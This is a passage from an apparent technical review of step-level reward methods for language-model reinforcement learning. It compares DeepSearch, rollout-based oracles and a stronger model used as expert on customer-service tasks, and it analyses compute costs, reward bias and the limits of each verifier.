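| Outcome reward, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95 |

With about the same compute, DeepSearch gained 1.25 points and ordinary training gained 0.08. Ordinary training still scored lower with almost six times as much compute. The paper also claims a 72-fold improvement in efficiency, but this compares DeepSearch's 330 hours with the 24,000 hours it took to produce the starting model, which DeepSearch also needed.

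DeepSearch's results depended as much on the details of the scoring as on the search. The basic version lowered the average to 60.27, below the starting model. A better rule for passing results back raised it to 61.38 when every step received the final result, and to 61.85 when each step received its own score. That difference of about half a point is weak evidence that separate step scores helped. The rest of the gain came from changes to the normalisation and to how the search chooses where to expand.

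The search is also slow. It took about 18 minutes per problem on 1,200 especially hard problems, whereas the Sokoban solver of Yuan and colleagues takes about a tenth of a second per move. The average reward on those 1,200 problems was −0.65, which implies that the search reached a correct answer on fewer than one in five.

### How the model's weaknesses enter the oracle

When a step's score comes from the model's own continuations, it measures how well the model can use that step. Suppose a sound method solves a problem, but the model completes the method correctly only 5 percent of the time, while its guesses are right 10 percent of the time. A perfect solver would score the sound method at 1 and a guess at 0.1. The model's rollouts would score them at 0.05 and 0.1, so training would favour guessing.

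The search also considers only the steps the model proposes. If the model never proposes the right method, a larger search budget may only produce more variations on the wrong one. The answer check is independent of the model and prevents it from rewarding its own wrong answers, but the check can't supply the missing method.

The first version of the VPR paper includes a play-out baseline that scored each move using the model's own continuations. On Sudoku, this baseline led to 34.7 percent of puzzles solved, compared with 48.4 percent for the outcome reward. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the estimates.

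Many of the estimates may also have been zero. The untrained model solved only 3.9 percent of the puzzles with its usual reasoning, and the play-outs skipped that reasoning to save time. If the model could finish an early position only once in 1,000 attempts, about 90 percent of 100-play-out sets would contain no success. Correct and wrong digits would then usually both earn a reward of zero. In Tic-Tac-Toe, where games are short and the model can easily reach the end, the same kind of reward worked nearly as well as VPR when the model moved first.

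Unlike a fixed solver, this type of oracle gives better estimates as the model gets better at finishing solutions, much as in expert iteration. Getting started is difficult, though, because the estimates are worst when the model is weakest.

### A stronger language model as the reference

A stronger language model can judge steps in tasks that no search program can handle. Yuan and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the expert on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a model talks to a customer and uses tools to look up and change records. At each position the student reached, the expert proposed three actions. The student received +1 for matching any of them, 0 for another valid action and −1 for an invalid one. A program compared tool calls directly, and a language model judged whether two messages meant the same thing.

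The expert also saw information hidden from the student, including the customer's full situation, the criteria for success and a list of actions that would resolve the case. To keep the expert's advice reliable, Yuan and colleagues trained the student only on tasks that the expert had solved in all four trial runs, which left 27 airline and 61 retail tasks. The test sets combined the official test tasks with the training tasks that the expert had failed at least once. The student took every test without the expert's help.

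| Test tasks | GRPO, outcome reward | VPR, expert's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 34.8 | 46.4 |
| Retail | 43.4 | 55.3 |

The student attempted each task three times, so its lead was 8 more successes in 69 airline attempts and 19 more in 159 retail attempts. The airline result alone could easily be chance, but the similar lead in retail makes a real benefit more likely. Neither model had trained on telecom, and the results on 114 telecom tasks were mixed. The expert's feedback may therefore have taught the student more about airline and retail procedures than about customer service in general.

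As in the game experiments, the comparison doesn't include a model trained only to copy the oracle, so the gain may come from the expert's information rather than from using rewards.

With only three reference actions, the verifier will miss some good ones. A good action that the expert chooses 10 percent of the time appears among its three proposals only 27 percent of the time, and otherwise the student earns 0 for it. Taking more samples would include more of these actions, but also more of the expert's mistakes.

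The hidden information makes the expert more accurate, but it can also make the expert's advice unfair to a student who lacks that information. Suppose a customer asks to return an item without saying which one. The expert can already see which item it is and might go straight to the return, while the student should ask. CAST's Minesweeper reward has a similar flaw because it depends on where the mines are, not only on what the player can see.

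An outside expert also avoids the circularity of self-generated rollouts, because its judgement doesn't depend on what the student can do. But it has weaknesses, and there is no exact program to catch them. The language model that compares messages can also make mistakes, which gives the student another possible way to get reward it hasn't earned. Each position also requires three answers from a large model, whereas the Sudoku verifier checks a digit in less than a tenth of a millisecond.
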